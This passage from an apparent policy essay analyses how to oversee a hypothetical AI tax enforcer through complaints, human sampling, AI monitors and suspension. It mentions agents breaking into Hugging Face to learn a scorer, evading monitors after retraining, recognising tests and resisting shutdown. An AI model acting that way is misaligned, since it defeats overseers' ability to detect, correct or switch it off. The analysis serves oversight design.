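The arithmetic is the same as for random inspection, except that the abuser is now the one who needs only a single success. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing review, doing serious damage and surviving later challenges. With 20 attempts at each of ten decision points, the chance of at least one success is 18%. With 50 decision points, it is 63%. If stable criteria help the successor learn from each attempt and double the chance per attempt to 0.2%, the overall chance rises to 86%. A limit of five attempts per decision point would then reduce it to 39%.

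Peterson's main results use a simpler formula, in which the chance of success is 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs)). In this formula, x is scale, s is codification, μ₀ is the vulnerability without standardised review, and η is how much scale and codification together add to that vulnerability. A government that will tolerate a risk of p must keep scale below (−ln(1 − p) − μ₀)/(ηs). If p is 20%, μ₀ is 0.05, η is 1 and s is 0.5, the limit is 35% of official decisions. Raising codification to 0.8 lowers the limit to 22%.

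This threshold is a level of risk that somebody has chosen, and the same formula applies above and below it. If codification stays fixed, each increase in scale adds less risk than the one before. Peterson's warning that danger can grow sharply is more convincing when codification rises along with scale, because doubling both quadruples the term ηxs.

Codification lowers one risk while raising the other. The figures below are invented, with μ₀ at 0.05 and ηx at 0.4.

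| Codification | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that abuse within the procedure succeeds | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| Half | 20% | 22% | 38% |
| Full | 15% | 36% | 46% |

The first steps towards standard procedures prevent much of the open abuse. Later steps prevent little more, but they keep making the boundary easier to learn, so the total risk starts to rise.

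Governments may find it hard to go back. A budget crisis might push a government past its threshold, and a later democratic government would inherit the system and the services that depend on it. Peterson shows that such a government may rationally repair only part of the system, because further repairs cost more than they seem to be worth.

He recommends judging a reform by what insiders, as well as overseers, learn from it, but does not conclude that governments should avoid audits or standards. Governments should limit how many variants political leaders can submit, keep those who evaluate proposals separate from those who carry them out, and provide remedies quick enough to reverse an abuse before it has much effect.

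None of this is evidence that such abuse has happened. Peterson assumes in the model that codification helps insiders, and he accepts that this could be wrong if clearer rules removed enough of the disputed cases. He also offers testable predictions. For example, after a change of government, disputed actions that pass review should be more common where AI-assisted review is broader and more stable.

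Peterson's insider is a politician, but an AI enforcer could be in a similar position. If it received a verdict on each proposed action, it would get more feedback in a day than an official gets in a career. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a scorer worked, which is some evidence that AI systems will probe a test. An enforcer might probe the limits of its mandate in the same way, but that is a guess. It would still be sensible to give most verdicts only to the people who supervise the enforcer.

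### Complaints

Complaints could control the tax enforcer only if the people it harmed knew that it had made a decision about them, which rule it had applied and what evidence it had used. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically, so each notice could easily include this information. That is an advantage over most human agencies. But the tax office would hold the records, and a complainant could prove little without a right to see them.

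People may also have less faith in a complaint channel that leads to a machine. In a survey experiment in Britain, Wuttke and colleagues gave people short descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the description stressed that nobody could understand, reverse or challenge the AI's decisions. The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether people would complain less.

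Whoever receives a complaint must be able to change more than the decision complained about. The department behind Robodebt cancelled the debts of people who challenged them and kept collecting from everyone else. If one AI system makes every decision, it is technically easy for the office to search its records for all the cases that share a proven error and reopen them together. The statute would have to require this, because an office that profits from the error will not do it voluntarily.

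Many people affected by overreach will not complain. If the tax enforcer starts pursuing unpaid wages, the workers who get their money will be pleased. The employers may owe the wages, and complaining would draw attention to that. Nobody gave the enforcer this power, but hardly anyone involved has a reason to object on that ground. Legislators could let civic groups complain without showing personal harm, but somebody would still have to examine the decisions that please people.

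AI systems that write complaints could help people who cannot afford a lawyer, but they could also produce more complaints than investigators can handle. The Federal Communications Commission had a similar problem in 2017, before modern language models. It received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet access, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

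Suppose the tax enforcer exceeds its mandate in 1,000 of its million daily decisions. At first, 20% of the victims complain, along with 1% of the people it treated properly. That makes 200 true complaints and 9,990 false ones. Investigators who can examine 1,000 complaints a day, chosen at random, will find about 20 true ones. Suppose free software then starts writing and filing complaints, and 90% of victims and 20% of everyone else complain. There are now 900 true complaints among 200,700, and the investigators find four or five of them.

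These figures are only an illustration, but the mechanism is general. The effort of filing used to discourage some people with weak cases, and an overseer who can no longer rely on that has to screen complaints another way. The overseer could require complainants to confirm their identity and cite a decision number. Software could then compare each claim with the enforcer's log and group similar complaints, so that investigators examined only a few from each group. A fee would also reduce the number of complaints, but it would keep out poorer victims, whom software had only recently helped to complain.

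### Inspection by people

The chance that a random sample contains a violation hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, so inspectors can use sampling even when it makes a million a day. Checking 3,000 of them at ten minutes each would occupy about 70 people. The table assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see.

| Overreaching decisions per day | Chance that one day's 3,000 checks find any | Days needed for a 95% chance |
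|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1 |
| 100 | 26% | 10 |
| 10 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1,000 |

Seventy inspectors could therefore discover widespread overreach almost at once, but rare overreach would take them much longer to find. At ten cases a day, about 230 people would suffer it before inspectors had an even chance of having seen one case, and about 1,000 before they had a 95% chance. This part of the argument rests on probability and would hold for any enforcer that behaves the same way whether or not inspectors will look.

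The assumption that inspectors recognise violations is weaker. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied developers who supervise AI agents that write software. They mostly skimmed the work, took the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, and relied on test results instead of checking the code. The study describes these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. A tax inspector with 40 files a day would probably do much the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who review only an AI system's outputs cannot reliably catch its errors, and that thorough testing beforehand costs more than most users can afford.

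Inspectors who read files one at a time would also miss overreach in the choice of targets. If the enforcer investigated mainly the supporters of one party, every file might still describe a genuine tax error. Inspectors would need figures on whom it investigates and whom it leaves alone. Campedelli distinguishes behaviour that breaks the law from behaviour that departs from expected norms, and suggests that a departure from norms can reveal a weakness before that weakness leads to lawbreaking. A sudden change in the enforcer's targets would therefore be worth investigating, even if no single decision looked unlawful.

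### AI systems as inspectors

Another AI system could read every decision and send the suspicious ones to people. Suppose it catches 90% of the decisions that exceed the mandate and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. If 1,000 decisions out of a million exceed the mandate, it flags 900 of them along with 9,990 proper ones. About 260 people could check all the flags, compared with 24,000 to read everything. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes supervising many AI agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention, and such a monitor is one way to solve it.

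A second monitor would help most if it made different mistakes from the first. If each monitor independently misses 10% of overreach, both miss only ten of the 1,000 cases. If the second instead misses 60% of the 100 cases that the first misses, both miss 60.

Two papers give direct evidence that AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Pairs agreed more when both models were accurate overall, and when they shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Hard questions did not seem to explain much of this, since similarity was only slightly greater on them.

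Choosing a different kind of monitor may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with systems built specifically to make judgments. The two kinds tended to make mistakes on the same cases, and using one to back up the other brought small gains. The data could not show why. These studies used questions and grading tasks rather than the limits of a legal mandate, so the size of the problem for an AI enforcer is unknown. They still give an agency good reason not to multiply its monitors' error rates as if the errors were independent.

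People then have to check the monitor. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the example of an imaginary intelligence agency with an AI agent that spots bomb threats in conversations. The agency's staff sample both the conversations the agent flagged and those it did not. They also compare the agent's flags with threats they learn about from other sources.

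Missed cases become harder to find by sampling as the monitor improves. In the tax example, the monitor misses 100 cases among about 989,000 unflagged decisions, so inspectors would need to check some 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. They could instead plant invented cases that they know exceed the mandate and count how many the monitor catches. This works if the planted cases resemble real ones, which is doubtful because AI models can sometimes recognise a test.

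Complaints can supply the outside information. If investigators uphold 50 complaints and the monitor flagged only 20 of those decisions, it missed 60% of the overreach found through complaints. An agency that closed its complaints office because it trusted the monitor would lose this check. The trial in Java provides weak evidence that citizens may also monitor less themselves once they expect an audit.

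Kolt calls AI monitoring promising but perilous. Monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and an undetected failure will do more harm if having monitors leads people to rely more on AI agents. He adds that monitoring identifies a problem without penalising or preventing it.

### Suspension, reversal and retraining

Officials fear for their budgets and careers, but an AI system has neither. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. Fining the tax enforcer would only move money between public accounts.

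Developers might build a system that cared about its own money or survival. Kolt thinks this could backfire, because an agent with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. He also observes that AI agents often do harm through incompetence when they meet a task unlike those in their training, and a threat cannot correct incompetence.

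Suspension is meant to stop the harm, so it can work without deterring the enforcer, but it has to be quick. Congress took about two years to curb the Federal Trade Commission's plan to regulate children's advertising, which never took effect. An AI enforcer that exceeded its mandate 1,000 times a day would do so 730,000 times in two years. Legislators would have to set the conditions for suspension in advance. For example, once investigators had upheld a certain number of complaints, the enforcer could lose the power to freeze accounts and have to send its proposals to a person instead.

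A partial suspension of this kind is more credible than switching off the whole system, which would stop tax collection. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible. It adds that effective oversight can be so burdensome that it removes the reason for using the agent. An agency can avoid some of that burden if it delays only irreversible actions and relies on partial suspension for the rest.

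An AI enforcer's decisions could be easier to reverse than a human agency's. If the log is complete, the office can find every decision of a certain kind and refund the money in days. Reversal helps the victims but, like a fine, gives the enforcer no reason to behave differently the next day.

Retraining can change the enforcer itself, which no legislature can do to an official, but it is hard to know what the enforcer has learned. Suppose developers retrain it to avoid the monitor's flags, and the flags fall from 10,000 a day to 1,000. The enforcer may have stopped exceeding its mandate, or it may have learned to exceed it in ways the monitor misses. To tell the difference, inspectors need a measure that developers did not use in the retraining, such as random checks by people or complaints that investigators have upheld. They should also treat the retrained version as a new agent and not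 credit it with the old version's good record.

Penalties still work on the people responsible. Gabison and Xian explain that American law can hold a principal liable for choosing an agent without reasonable care or for failing to supervise it, and that many scholars want AI suppliers to pay when their systems fail. Suppliers resist because they cannot predict how customers will use their products. The Gujarat trial is an encouraging analogy because auditors reported more honestly once the factories they audited no longer paid them.

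For the tax enforcer, the managers who matter are those who decide what it may do and whether to investigate a warning. Governments often limit their own liability, so a legislature that wanted these managers to worry about overreach would have to provide for liability in the statute. It would also have to decide where the fines go, because if the tax office keeps them, its managers will gain even from fines the enforcer had no power to impose.
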